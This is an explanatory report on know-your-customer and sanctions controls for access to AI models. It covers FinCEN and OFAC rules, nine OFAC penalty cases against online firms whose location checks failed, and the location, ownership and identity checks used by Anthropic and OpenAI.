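# Know-your-customer controls for AI model access and how they are evaded

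## What customer checks are, and what the law asks of banks and AI companies

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a seller's procedure for establishing who a customer is, who owns it and whether the seller may serve it. Banks have long run these checks to keep out money launderers and people under economic sanctions. Companies that sell access to AI models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), now run them too, to keep out prohibited users, meaning people and organisations barred by law or by the company's own terms. A check can use only the information that reaches the seller, which for an AI model depends heavily on the route a request takes.

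### One request, two routes

A lawyer who wants a model to summarise a contract can buy access from the provider, the company that runs the model. The provider may sell access through a chat product or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

Suppose first that the lawyer opens an account directly with the provider. The provider then has an account name and email address, a payment method, the text of the request, and the network address it came from, which gives a rough location. None of these fully identifies the lawyer. The name is whatever the lawyer typed, the card may belong to the firm, and three colleagues may share the login. The network address may belong to a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through a server elsewhere and shows that server's address instead of the user's. Still, all four pieces of information relate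 to the same customer, and the provider can compare them with one another.

Now suppose the lawyer uses a contract-review app. The lawyer pastes in the contract, and the app's server adds instructions and sends both to the model under the app maker's account. The provider again sees an account, a payment method, a network address and some text, but the first three describe the app maker. Only the contract comes from the lawyer, and the provider can rarely tell from a contract who is reading it. The app maker may have recorded the lawyer's name, card and location, but the provider doesn't receive them.

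A wrapper is an ordinary commercial product that passes its users' requests to another company's model under the product maker's account. A relay, also called a transfer station or shadow API, is an unauthorised reseller's server that forwards requests to a provider under accounts the reseller controls. The data that reach the provider can look much the same in both cases, but the provider can require a wrapper's maker to check its own users, which it cannot do with a relay it does not know about.

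Customer checks can also fail to identify the user when no forwarding is involved. Anthropic reported in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from places it bars, including China, kept accessing its services through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. The name, card and network address on such an account may all be accurate, but they don't show who owns the subsidiary.

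### What each step of a check can establish

FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau responsible for anti-money-laundering rules, requires banks to carry out "customer due diligence" (CDD). Its *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explain what that involves when the customer is a company.

The first step is *identification*, in which the bank collects a name, date of birth, address and government identification number for each person it has to know about. Collecting these details does not confirm that they are true.

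*Verification* tests the claim. A bank can ask for an unexpired government ID with a photograph, or it can check without one by contacting the person, comparing the details with other sources, asking other financial institutions for references or obtaining a financial statement. FinCEN accepts photocopies of identity documents when a bank is verifying a company's owners. Done well, verification shows that a real person matches the details, but not whom that person is acting for.

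The rule on *beneficial ownership*, meaning who ultimately owns or controls the customer, is meant to close that gap. The bank must identify every individual who holds 25% or more of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it, which makes between one and five people. Customers may not name nominees or "straw men". But the bank gets its information from whoever is opening the account, "need not independently investigate" the ownership structure, and may rely on the answer unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. This step therefore yields a declaration that can serve as evidence if it later proves false, but it will not stop a customer who is prepared to lie.

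*Screening* compares names and places with sanctions lists. Most organisations do it with software, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a guide from the Treasury office that administers and enforces US sanctions. A clean result means that none of the names the seller collected is on the list, so it means very little if the seller collected the wrong names. A customer can't use an OFAC certificate to prove that it is not sanctioned, because OFAC issues none and publishes no "safe list".

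An online seller usually screens customers by location by working out where their connections come from. Cooley's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* (2021), a law firm's summary, lists some of the methods OFAC suggested to cryptocurrency companies. These include comparing network addresses with those of known VPNs, looking for "improbable logins", such as a user who appears in the United States and shortly afterwards in Japan, and checking email addresses and transaction records for clues to location. These methods can expose a false location but are much weaker at proving that a location is true.

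*Ongoing monitoring* is the last step and the only one based mainly on what the customer does. The bank works out what the account is for, watches for activity that does not fit, reports what looks suspicious and updates its records according to risk. Monitoring can catch a customer who passed every earlier step truthfully and then let somebody else use the account. The equivalent for an AI provider is monitoring the volume, timing and content of requests.

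These checks cost money and try people's patience, and regulators sometimes relax them. In February 2026 FinCEN told banks that they no longer had to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account. Banks may now limit this check to the first account, to cases where they learn of facts that cast doubt on the earlier answer, and to cases where their own risk procedures call for it.

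The CDD rule covers federally regulated banks, federally insured credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and dealers, and two kinds of firm in the futures and commodities trade. It does not cover AI companies, so it does not require them to ask customers for a passport. Sanctions law does apply to AI companies, but it works on a different principle.

### Sanctions law and the 50 percent rule

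Every company in the United States, and every US citizen and permanent resident anywhere in the world, must comply with US sanctions, so a model provider in San Francisco has the same obligation as a bank in New York. OFAC prescribes no particular check. It says its basic requirement is that people not violate the sanctions programmes it administers. According to its compliance framework, the regulations "do not require a formal" compliance programme, though OFAC strongly encourages one. A seller that checks carefully and still serves a sanctioned customer may have broken sanctions law, whereas a bank that follows FinCEN's procedure has met the CDD rule even if the customer told it a plausible lie.

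OFAC's prohibitions take several forms, and the two most relevant here target listed persons and whole territories. The main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, holds thousands of names. US persons generally may not deal with anyone on it and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person. The legal term for this status is "blocked". As of October 2026, OFAC counted Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics as subject to broad territorial sanctions. Russia faces narrower prohibitions on certain goods and services. In the embargoed places, even users with a clean record are generally prohibited customers, although licences and exemptions, such as the one for personal communications, allow some dealings.

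OFAC can impose a civil penalty even if the seller neither knew nor had reason to know that it was committing a violation, as Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a legal practice guide, explains. Criminal cases typically require a wilful or knowing violation. Under the statute behind most sanctions programmes, the maximum civil penalty per violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set the fixed amount, which still applies because OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office, froze such amounts for 2026.

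What the seller knew does affect the size of the penalty. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) consider the violator's awareness, the quality of its compliance programme and its cooperation, and they cut the starting penalty by at least half for a company that reports itself. During the drafting, one commenter asked OFAC to stop considering whether a violator had "reason to know" of the violation. OFAC refused, saying the change would invite "willful blindness". A company that stored its customers' IP addresses for years but never checked their locations may therefore struggle to argue that it had no reason to know where those customers were.

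The 50 percent rule also blocks any company in which blocked persons own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, even if the company isn't on the name list.

OFAC checks each link in an ownership chain separately and treats a company as blocked if a blocked person or company owns at least half of it. Suppose a listed person, X, owns 60% of company A, and A owns 55% of company B. A counts as blocked because X owns at least half of it, and B counts as blocked because A owns at least half of it. Multiplying the stakes would give X an economic share of only 33% of B (0.60 × 0.55), which could wrongly suggest that B is safe to serve. OFAC's own guidance uses an example with 50% at each link, where multiplying would give X only 25% of the second company.

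The rule also adds holdings together, so a company is blocked if two listed people own 25% each. In the chain above, if A's stake in B fell to 45%, the rule would no longer cover B unless another blocked owner, such as X personally, acquired 5%.

The bank rule instead uses each individual's total share of the customer. In FinCEN's example, Betty holds 20% of a customer through one company and 16⅔% through another, so her total of 36⅔% puts her over the 25% threshold. The two rules can give different results if OFAC's thin chain has a third link, so that X owns half of A, A owns half of B, and B owns half of C. C counts as blocked, even though X's 12.5% share of C is well below the level at which a bank must record an owner. A seller that copies only the ownership question from the bank rule could therefore miss a customer that sanctions law forbids it to serve.

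The arithmetic also assumes that the shares belong to the people who appear to hold them. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns that a transfer on paper does not end a blocked person's interest in property. It gives the example of Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire under US sanctions, who had moved a Cypriot company into four Liechtenstein foundations, each for the benefit of one of his minor children. OFAC concluded that he had kept an interest in the foundations. It also fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million for managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment through his nephew and failing to comply with a subpoena. GVA Capital knew that the nephew was acting for the oligarch, which a seller with only an ownership chart would have had more trouble discovering.

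### Three sources of restriction on model access

An AI provider has three reasons to turn a customer away: sanctions, export controls, and its own terms of service. They differ in whom they exclude and in who is held responsible when a prohibited user gains access.

| Source | Whom it excludes | Does it cover remote use of a model? | Who is answerable when a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions law | Listed persons, companies they own by half or more, most dealings with embargoed places | Yes | The provider, even without knowledge |
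| Export controls | Destinations, users and uses for which the Commerce Department requires a licence | Contested | The provider, if access counts as an export |
| Provider's terms | Whomever the provider chooses | Yes, by contract | The user, for breach of contract |

Sanctions law covers services as well as goods. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in its *OFAC Year-in-Review 2021 Part II*, read a settlement with the German software company SAP as confirming that parties in Iran may not benefit from US cloud services, even by remote access from abroad.

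The Commerce Department runs export controls, a separate body of law that governs the movement of goods, software and technology out of the country or into foreign hands. For years the department held that using cloud software remotely, with no transfer of the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces that position through three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and describes a June 2026 letter to Anthropic that departed from it. The law firm pointed to a bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, as a sign that the department needed new powers to regulate remote access.

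A provider's terms can be stricter than either body of law. Anthropic's terms exclude whole regions because of what the company calls "legal, regulatory, and security risks". Since September 2025, they have also excluded companies more than 50% owned by firms based in those regions.

Most blocking of users in China rests on these contract terms. China is not under an OFAC embargo, and an ordinary Chinese software firm is on no sanctions list. If a provider's location check fails and lets in a user in Iran, the provider may have violated US law and may owe a penalty, even if the mistake was honest. If the check lets in an ordinary user in Shanghai, the user has broken a contract, and the provider can close the account or sue but has no liability to OFAC. Sanctions law applies in full, however, if the Shanghai user is a listed person or works for a company at least half owned by listed persons.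 Otherwise, the provider decides how thoroughly to check, and it collects the user's fees until it detects the violation.

### Three questions for each case

Banks, software sellers and AI companies are subject to different laws, but all have let prohibited users through, for different reasons. We can compare their cases by asking three questions about each.

When OFAC sets penalties, it distinguishes between a company that ignored revealing information it already had and one that could not see who its customer was selling to.

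A customer check fails if it lets through a traveller who logs in from the wrong country or a company that hides its owner, but the two do different harm, and the same remedy will rarely stop both.

Customer checks can flag honest people who merely share a name with someone on a sanctions list. OFAC advises them to send the company a screenshot of the list entry with a copy of their identification, and to apply for a licence if their money is already frozen.

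## Online services fined for serving customers in sanctioned places

OFAC has penalised many online businesses for serving people in places such as Iran, Cuba and Crimea. It describes each case in a short enforcement release that explains what went wrong and how it set the penalty. Nine of these releases, dated 2019 to 2026, concern an app store, a retailer, two stockbrokers and five cryptocurrency firms. All nine firms settled without a final finding that they broke the law, so OFAC writes of "apparent violations". Each firm already held information that pointed to the prohibited customers.

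### Names the software failed to match

On 24 February 2015 OFAC put SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, on its main sanctions list as a narcotics trafficker. Apple screened its developers against the new entries the same day but missed SIS. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple later found that its software had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The suffix "d.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

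Apple also had SIS's address, which matched the one OFAC had published, and the full name of its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, whom OFAC had listed on the same day as SIS. But Apple recorded Stjepanovic as an "account administrator" and screened only the people it recorded as "developers". SIS then transferred its apps to two other companies. One had been incorporated days after the listing. The owner of the other took over SIS's account and replaced its bank details with his own, and nobody at Apple reviewed the change. Apple identified SIS as sanctioned in February 2017, after improving its screening tool, but still kept paying the company that had received the first batch of apps.

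Amazon's software similarly failed to recognize some sanctioned places. OFAC (2020) found that it did not flag orders addressed to "Yalta, Krimea", although Yalta is a city in Crimea and "Krimea" is a common variant spelling. It also let through orders for Iranian embassies in other countries. Looser matching would catch such orders, but it would also delay parcels to a Yalta Street elsewhere. Spelling explains only some of the failures, since the software also missed people on the sanctions list in several hundred instances where their names and addresses were spelled correctly.

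Flagging a sanctioned customer does little good if staff don't act on the alert. In June 2019, software at Interactive Brokers, an online stockbroker based in Connecticut, flagged a customer as a possible match for a person under Syria sanctions. The firm had too few people to review alerts and no clear procedure for deciding which were urgent. OFAC (2025) found that the firm processed about $339,000 in transfers for this customer over the next two weeks and took more than a month to block the account. In another case, staff dismissed a correct alert as false after reviewing it.

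### How a network address becomes a location

Most of the other cases depend on IP addresses, the numbers computers use to send data to one another over the internet. Internet providers and other organisations hold these addresses in ranges. Commercial databases record who uses each range and roughly where, so a seller can look up the address of an incoming connection to get a country and often a city. The country is usually right, but the city is less reliable. Entries go out of date when ranges pass to new users. As part of its settlement, Amazon automated updates to its map of ranges in sanctioned places.

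Crimea is especially hard to block this way because it has no country code of its own, so sellers have to block it by city, region or internet provider. Interactive Brokers didn't add Crimea to its block list until May 2019, or Sevastopol, one of Crimea's main cities, until June 2021. At Poloniex, a cryptocurrency exchange, Crimea accounted for 57,263 of 65,942 apparent violations. The exchange eventually blocked IP address ranges belonging to Crimean internet providers and searched its account records for the names of Crimean towns.

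A VPN defeats the lookup because the database gives the location of the VPN's server instead of the customer's. A seller that recognises a VPN address learns only that the customer is using a VPN, which many people do for privacy or because an employer requires it.

### Location data that firms held but did not use

BitGo, a Californian company that provides digital wallets, recorded the IP address of each login for security purposes but never used the records to check whether customers were in sanctioned places. Until April 2018, a customer could open an account with only a name and an email address. After that, BitGo also asked for a country but generally did not verify the answer. OFAC (2020) counted 183 transactions by users in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria over nearly five years, totaling $9,127.79, or about $50 each.

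Reed Smith's *OFAC settles investigation into crypto platform for sanctions violations* describes a 2023 case in which customers of a trading platform also got past the screening by selecting a country that was not under sanctions. According to Business Law Today, the cryptocurrency exchange Bittrex disregarded even the Iranian passports that customers supplied, and it later paid a penalty of more than $24 million.

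BitPay, a company based in Atlanta, lets merchants accept cryptocurrency by taking a buyer's payment, converting it to ordinary money and passing it on. It screened the merchants carefully but did not treat the buyers as customers who also needed screening, even though it sometimes received their names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, and from November 2017 their IP addresses. OFAC (2021) counted 2,102 payments worth $128,582.61 from buyers in sanctioned places. The Block's *BitPay settles with OFAC over alleged sanctions violations* (2021) reports BitPay's reply that most of these payments were for less than $100 and went on web hosting and gaming, which the company regarded as a testament to its compliance programme.

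A company that sells to other businesses may know its direct customers well but know little about their users. SAP and Microsoft also had this problem when they sold software through distributors. An AI provider that vets only the maker of a wrapper is in a similar position, though it may not receive data about the wrapper's users, as BitPay did about the buyers.

Kraken, another cryptocurrency exchange, checked customers' IP addresses when they opened accounts but did not block later transactions by location. OFAC (2022) found 826 transactions, worth about $1.68 million, by people who had opened accounts outside sanctioned places and then appeared to be in Iran. OFAC treated every transaction as an apparent violation, without separating customers who may have been visiting Iran from those who may have lived there all along.

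Poloniex began reviewing new customers' addresses in May 2015, sixteen months after it opened, but did not review those of existing customers. Existing customers who had given an address in a sanctioned place could generally keep trading. Poloniex also began monitoring logins from sanctioned places that month and closed some accounts as a result, but it did not start blocking the IP addresses until June 2017. OFAC (2023) traced all 65,942 apparent violations to 232 customers.

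### Blocks that stopped working

The two stockbrokers had location blocks that should have worked. At Interactive Brokers, more than 200 account holders made nearly 12,000 transactions from Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea between 2016 and 2021. The vast majority had said they ordinarily lived in a permitted country. The firm blocked IP addresses throughout this period, but the blocks had gaps for Crimea, and a software bug let some users in through its desktop and mobile apps. The firm told Compliance Week that the settlement reflected its "proactive approach to compliance" (*Interactive Brokers to pay $11.8M to settle thousands of U.S. sanction violations*).

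TradeStation, a stockbroker in Florida, had two controls to block users in sanctioned places. A firewall refused connections from those places, and a login check looked up the user's IP address. The login check stopped working for mobile users in April 2018, when TradeStation introduced new mobile software that ran from a server in the United States. The check then read the server's address instead of the user's, so every mobile user seemed to be in the United States. On 21 June 2021, an employee turned off the firewall to install an update and forgot to turn it back on.

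For almost a year, nobody at TradeStation noticed that customers in sanctioned places were getting past its blocks. The firm had built a tool to test the blocks by imitating login attempts from those places, but its internet and cloud providers stopped the test traffic before it arrived. TradeStation dropped the tool in November 2021 and didn't replace it. It also paid for a daily email listing the attempts its blocks had stopped, but an employee let the subscription lapse, and for more than eight months the compliance staff didn't ask why the emails had stopped. OFAC (2026) counted 481 trades, worth $4,442,645, by customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea.

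An AI provider has the same problem when requests come through a wrapper. TradeStation owned the intermediate server and could fix the check itself, but the AI provider has to rely on the wrapper's maker to pass on the user's location.

### Staff who recommended VPNs

Exodus, a Nebraska company, makes a free cryptocurrency wallet that connects users to outside exchanges. Its terms of use barred people in embargoed countries, but it had not trained its staff on the rule. OFAC (2025) found that between October 2017 and January 2019, its staff gave technical help 254 times to users who had said they were in Iran.

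In spring 2018 one of the partner exchanges began blocking Iranian IP addresses, and Iranian users wrote to Exodus to ask why they could no longer trade. The chief executive told staff that the exchange was probably complying with US sanctions. On 12 occasions staff gave users in Iran this explanation and still recommended a VPN. One employee wrote that the exchange "will not be able to detect you are from Iran" if the user turned on a VPN.

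OFAC called the conduct on those 12 occasions wilful and reckless. It faulted management for acknowledging that the exchange had to comply with sanctions without addressing whether Exodus did too. OFAC also wrote in the settlement agreement that staff did not fully understand how sanctions applied to Exodus, and that the company made no serious attempt to find out until it consulted outside lawyers in December 2018. According to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC to Fine Digital Assets Firm for Sanctions Violations, Company Says* (2025), Exodus said that its settlement was not an admission of liability. Commercial motives played a larger part at Binance, a much bigger exchange whose managers also encouraged VPN use.

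### Combining signals, and who pays for it

Because a VPN changes only the network address, OFAC expects firms to compare that address with everything else they know about the customer. It mentions passports and customers' statements about their location in the Exodus release, and adds VPN-detection software in the TradeStation release. BitPay now also checks postal addresses and the country endings of email addresses. Interactive Brokers built a tool to detect repeated connection attempts from sanctioned places. A customer can falsify any of these details but must falsify all of them consistently to avoid suspicion.

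Each additional signal can also lead a firm to reject honest customers. Exodus's staff routinely recommended VPNs to users everywhere for privacy and security, so a firm that refused all VPN connections would turn away many legitimate customers. An Iranian passport is evidence of nationality, but the embargo mainly concerns residence, so a firm that rejected every Iranian passport would shut out Iranians who had settled in Canada.

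BitPay limits the burden on customers by requiring photo identification and a selfie only from buyers who pay $3,000 or more. The average payment in its OFAC case was about $61, so this rule would have stopped few of the payments. The address and IP checks could have stopped many, and they require nothing extra from the buyer. Poloniex's later owner was stricter and froze users' accounts until they had completed verification. OFAC's nine releases do not include a count of the legitimate customers whom such measures delayed or drove away.

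### How OFAC calculates a penalty

OFAC starts from a base penalty that depends on whether the firm reported itself and whether OFAC considers the case "egregious", its term for the most serious conduct, such as wilful or reckless violations.

| | Firm reported itself | Firm did not report itself |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the value of each transaction, up to a cap | An amount from a fixed schedule for each transaction, up to a cap |
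| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

Kraken reported itself and OFAC judged the case non-egregious, so the base penalty was half of $1,680,577.10, or $840,288.55. OFAC held it against Kraken that the company had IP data suggesting the transactions came from Iran, but gave it credit for a clean record over the previous five years, its cooperation and the controls it had since added. The final penalty was $362,158.70, 57% below the base. Kraken also agreed to spend $100,000 on compliance. OFAC does not publish a weight for each factor, so outsiders can calculate the base penalty but not the reduction.

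BitGo did not report itself, and its case was non-egregious. OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022) explains that the base penalty in such cases comes from a schedule, which assigns $1,000 to any transaction worth less than that. BitGo's 183 small transactions, worth $9,127.79 in total, therefore produced a base penalty of $183,000, about 20 times their value. If BitGo had reported itself first, the base penalty would have been half their value, or about $4,564.

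| Firm and year of settlement | Apparent violations | Transaction value | Reported itself? | Base amount | Penalty | Penalty per $1 of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2019 | 47 payments | $1.15 million | Yes | $576,434 | $466,912 | $0.41 |
| Amazon, 2020 | Not given | $269,000 | Yes | $134,523 | $134,523 | $0.50 |
| BitGo, 2020 | 183 | $9,128 | No | $183,000 | $98,830 | $10.83 |
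| BitPay, 2021 | 2,102 | $128,583 | No | $2.26 million | $507,375 | $3.95 |
| Kraken, 2022 | 826 | $1.68 million | Yes | $840,289 | $362,159 | $0.22 |
| Poloniex, 2023 | 65,942 | $15.3 million | No | $99.2 million | $7.59 million | $0.50 |
| Interactive Brokers, 2025 | 12,367 | About $120 million (twice the base) | Yes | $60.1 million | $11.8 million | $0.10 |
| Exodus, 2025 | 254 | Not given | No | $4.77 million | $3.10 million | Not available |
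| TradeStation, 2026 | 481 | $4.44 million | Yes | $2.22 million | $1.11 million | $0.25 |

None of the firms that reported themselves paid more than 50 cents per dollar of transactions. BitGo and BitPay paid far more per dollar, mainly because the schedule produces high penalties for large numbers of small payments. Poloniex would have paid more than six dollars per dollar if OFAC had not cut its base penalty by 92%, partly because the exchange's system processed customers' orders as many tiny transactions, some worth less than $1. Requests to an AI model can also cost very little each. These settlements do not show whether OFAC would count a model provider's violations by request, invoice or account.

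Wilfulness raises the penalty much more. The 12 conversations in which Exodus recommended a VPN each carried the legal maximum of $377,700, for a total of $4,532,400. The other 242 carried $1,000 each. Fewer than 5% of the conversations accounted for 95% of the base penalty. Exodus said it had made a voluntary self-disclosure, but OFAC did not credit it with one. Under OFAC's guidelines, a disclosure generally earns no credit if the agency already knows of the conduct, and Exodus had received a subpoena in 2018.

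The value of a firm's transactions is a poor guide to what it gained from them. TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from its 481 trades, and its penalty was more than 550 times that. The risk of a penalty didn't lead the firm to test its blocks, even though OFAC had warned it earlier in 2021 about other faults in its location software.

OFAC moved its penalty provisions into a new part of its regulations in September 2026, but the change records existing practice, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

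### Why the settlements give no rate of evasion

OFAC publishes very few cases. *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, by the law firm Sidley, counts 17 public actions in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, across all industries. OFAC also handles some cases privately. Its 2021 cautionary letter to TradeStation became public only because the firm failed again and OFAC mentioned the letter in the later release.

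Five of the nine firms reported their own violations, which they found by reviewing their records. A firm that keeps no IP logs, or never examines them, will find few violations to report. Interactive Brokers may look worse than its competitors partly because it spent years searching for its own violations.

The counts also consist largely of customers who did not hide where they were, because OFAC and the firms identified most of the violations from IP addresses, postal addresses or customers' own statements. Somebody in Tehran who always used a VPN and gave a false address in Dubai would probably not be counted. OFAC would also have had great difficulty proving a case against a firm that had no information revealing its customers' locations, which is why all nine firms had some.

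The same bias affects evidence that controls work. OFAC says that Poloniex's new measures substantially reduced the rate of violations from late 2017. Some users probably gave up, but others may have started using VPNs, which would also have lowered the recorded rate.

The percentages in the releases do not measure evasion either. Interactive Brokers' violations made up less than 0.0001% of its trading volume, but a rate of evasion would be the share of prohibited customers who got in among all those who tried. TradeStation's daily emails recorded some of the failed attempts until the subscription lapsed, but OFAC published no totals from them, and they would not have included successful attempts made through VPNs. To measure how often a check fails, a researcher has to know in advance which applicants the firm should refuse.

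## How Anthropic and OpenAI check location, ownership and identity

Anthropic and OpenAI started with location blocks much like those of the firms OFAC fined. Anthropic has since added a rule about who owns a customer and an identity check for selected users. OpenAI has added checks on developers and on services that pass its models on to other people. Chinese companies have reportedly kept using Claude despite these controls. Some people in countries where Claude is allowed say Anthropic closed their accounts.

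| Date | Company | Control |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2024 | Anthropic | List of countries and regions where people may use Claude |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Block on API traffic from China and other unsupported places |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Identity check on developers who want certain advanced models |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Bar on companies more than 50% owned from unsupported regions |
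| April 2026 | Anthropic | ID and selfie checks for selected users |
| 12 November 2026 | Anthropic | Updated usage policy |
| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI | Approval for services that give others direct access to its models |

### Location, phone numbers and payment cards

Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers buying Claude through Google's cloud already included its list of supported regions. Businesses and API customers accept the list under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, and Anthropic tells users of its chat product that they must be physically in a supported region. The rule depends on where the user is, so a British subscriber may not use Claude on a trip to Moscow, but a Russian tourist in London may, unless another rule excludes them.

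OpenAI also left China off its list of supported countries, but developers there used its API anyway. In June 2024 it warned them that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. A request that passes such a block comes from a network address outside those places, but that address may belong to a VPN, as with the stockbrokers and cryptocurrency exchanges.

Anthropic has also asked new users of its chat product to confirm a phone number by entering a code from a text message. A correct code shows that the user could read messages sent to that number at the time. The number's country code shows where it was issued, which may not be where the phone is.

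Payment gives Anthropic another clue. When a card fails, Anthropic tells the customer to make sure that the billing address matches the card's country of origin and is in a supported location. A successful payment shows that someone with an acceptable card paid, but that person could be the user's employer or a relative. Free users don't need a card.

A false location is harder to maintain when the network address, phone number and card all have to match. Mismatches can also have innocent causes. For example, a student who has just moved from Moscow to Berlin may have a German network address, a Russian phone number and no German bank account yet.

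### Ownership

Anthropic began excluding companies based on their ownership in September 2025 because foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could pass all these checks honestly. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their staff prefer. It also argued, partly on commercial grounds, that such companies could use Claude to develop their own AI and compete with American and allied firms.

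The rule covers customers who reach Claude through cloud services as well as those who buy directly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. An Anthropic executive acknowledged that competitors would probably gain some of the lost business, and The Decoder put the effect on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specialises in the AI industry, called the rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

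In July 2026, Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier AI company that bars Chinese-owned companies based outside China, in a statement quoted in The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). If that is right, Google does not bar these companies, though it also limits its Gemini API to listed countries.

Anthropic's threshold differs slightly from OFAC's. If a Chinese company and a French company each owned exactly half of a joint venture in Paris, and the Chinese company were on OFAC's main sanctions list, the 50 percent rule would block the venture. Anthropic's ownership threshold would not exclude it, because neither company owns more than half. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) explains that Anthropic's policy also excludes companies that people or organisations in an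 unsupported region control by other means. Anthropic could therefore still exclude the venture if the Chinese owner's voting rights gave it control.

To apply the rule, Anthropic has to find out who the owners are. Some company registers don't publish shareholders, and those that do can't show whether a shareholder is acting for somebody else, which was the difficulty with the Potanin foundations and the oligarch's nephew.

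Anthropic also bars companies registered in an unsupported region and their employees from using Claude, even if the employees work in a supported country, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). An accountant who lives in Berlin and works remotely for a Moscow firm could have a German network address, phone number and payment card, none of which would reveal the employer.

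### Identity documents

OpenAI introduced organisation verification for its API in April 2025. Someone from a developer's organisation submits a government ID from a supported country, and the organisation can then use certain advanced models. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for one person to open accounts for many others. The check gives OpenAI the name of a real person willing to vouch for the account, but it does not prove that this person owns the organisation or will use the model.

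Anthropic began asking selected users for ID in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). It may ask after someone uses Claude from an unsupported region or when it sees signs that somebody is reselling Claude without permission. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* also mentions ID requests for access to "certain capabilities", which it does not name, and during routine platform checks.

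The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts only the physical document, not a photocopy, screenshot or digital driving licence. This requirement is stricter than FinCEN's rule on company owners. Persona Identities, an outside verification company, runs the check, and Anthropic says it usually takes less than five minutes. Users can try again if a photo is blurry or a document is unreadable.

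Checking a selfie against an identity document shows that the person matches the document at the time of the check. It doesn't show who uses the account afterwards, and resellers in China have recruited people to pass such checks for others. It also doesn't show who owns a company. Even a genuine passport shows citizenship, but Anthropic mainly needs to know where the user is, because its regional rule depends on location.

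An ID check can still make other rules easier to enforce. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research firm Forrester expects the check to help Anthropic connect users with their activity and to deter some attackers. Someone who loses an account can easily get a new email address, but will have more trouble passing a face and passport check under a new identity.

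### The rules of November 2026

Anthropic published its current usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications. On 11 November Russian media and Telegram channels nevertheless reported that employees of Russian companies abroad were about to lose access. Meduza compared Anthropic's supported-regions page with the version of 12 May and found no change.

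Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from accessing its services from unsupported regions or helping others do so. It also prohibits reselling or forwarding access without authorisation, explicitly including services that route other people's requests through consumer subscriptions. A user who loses an account may not open another, and other users may not lend them one. These rules give Anthropic grounds to close an account once it detects a violation, but they do not help it establish who a customer is.

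OpenAI's latest change, which took effect on 20 November 2026, requires company approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports. The rule covers model routers, which let a customer reach models from several companies through one service, and AI gateways, which manage the traffic between a customer's software and the models. An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need this approval, so the contract-review app described earlier could carry on as before, subject to OpenAI's other rules.

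Approved services must have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) interprets coordinated enforcement to mean that a user banned by one service is not allowed to move to another. That would require the services to recognise the same person, which is difficult if all they have is an email address. OpenAI's approval establishes who runs a service and what safeguards it has promised, but the service still has to find out who its users are.

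### How Chinese companies reportedly kept using Claude

The Financial Times reported in mid-2026 that several Chinese companies had gained unauthorised access to Claude. Its account, relayed by The News International, came from unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. They said the payments group Ant had used the programming tool Claude Code "through workarounds". TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had reportedly reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions that they used through VPNs. Other companies had reportedly used foreign subsidiaries to reach Claude through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

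If the ByteDance account is accurate, Anthropic's customer was an individual engineer. The engineer's name and card could have been genuine, and Anthropic couldn't see that ByteDance reimbursed the engineer. The ownership rule would not have helped unless Anthropic could connect the account with the employer. An ID check could have confirmed who the engineer was without revealing the employer or the user's location.

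If the subsidiary uses Azure, somebody has to trace its ownership back to China. Microsoft deals with the customer directly, so Anthropic depends partly on what Microsoft knows and does.

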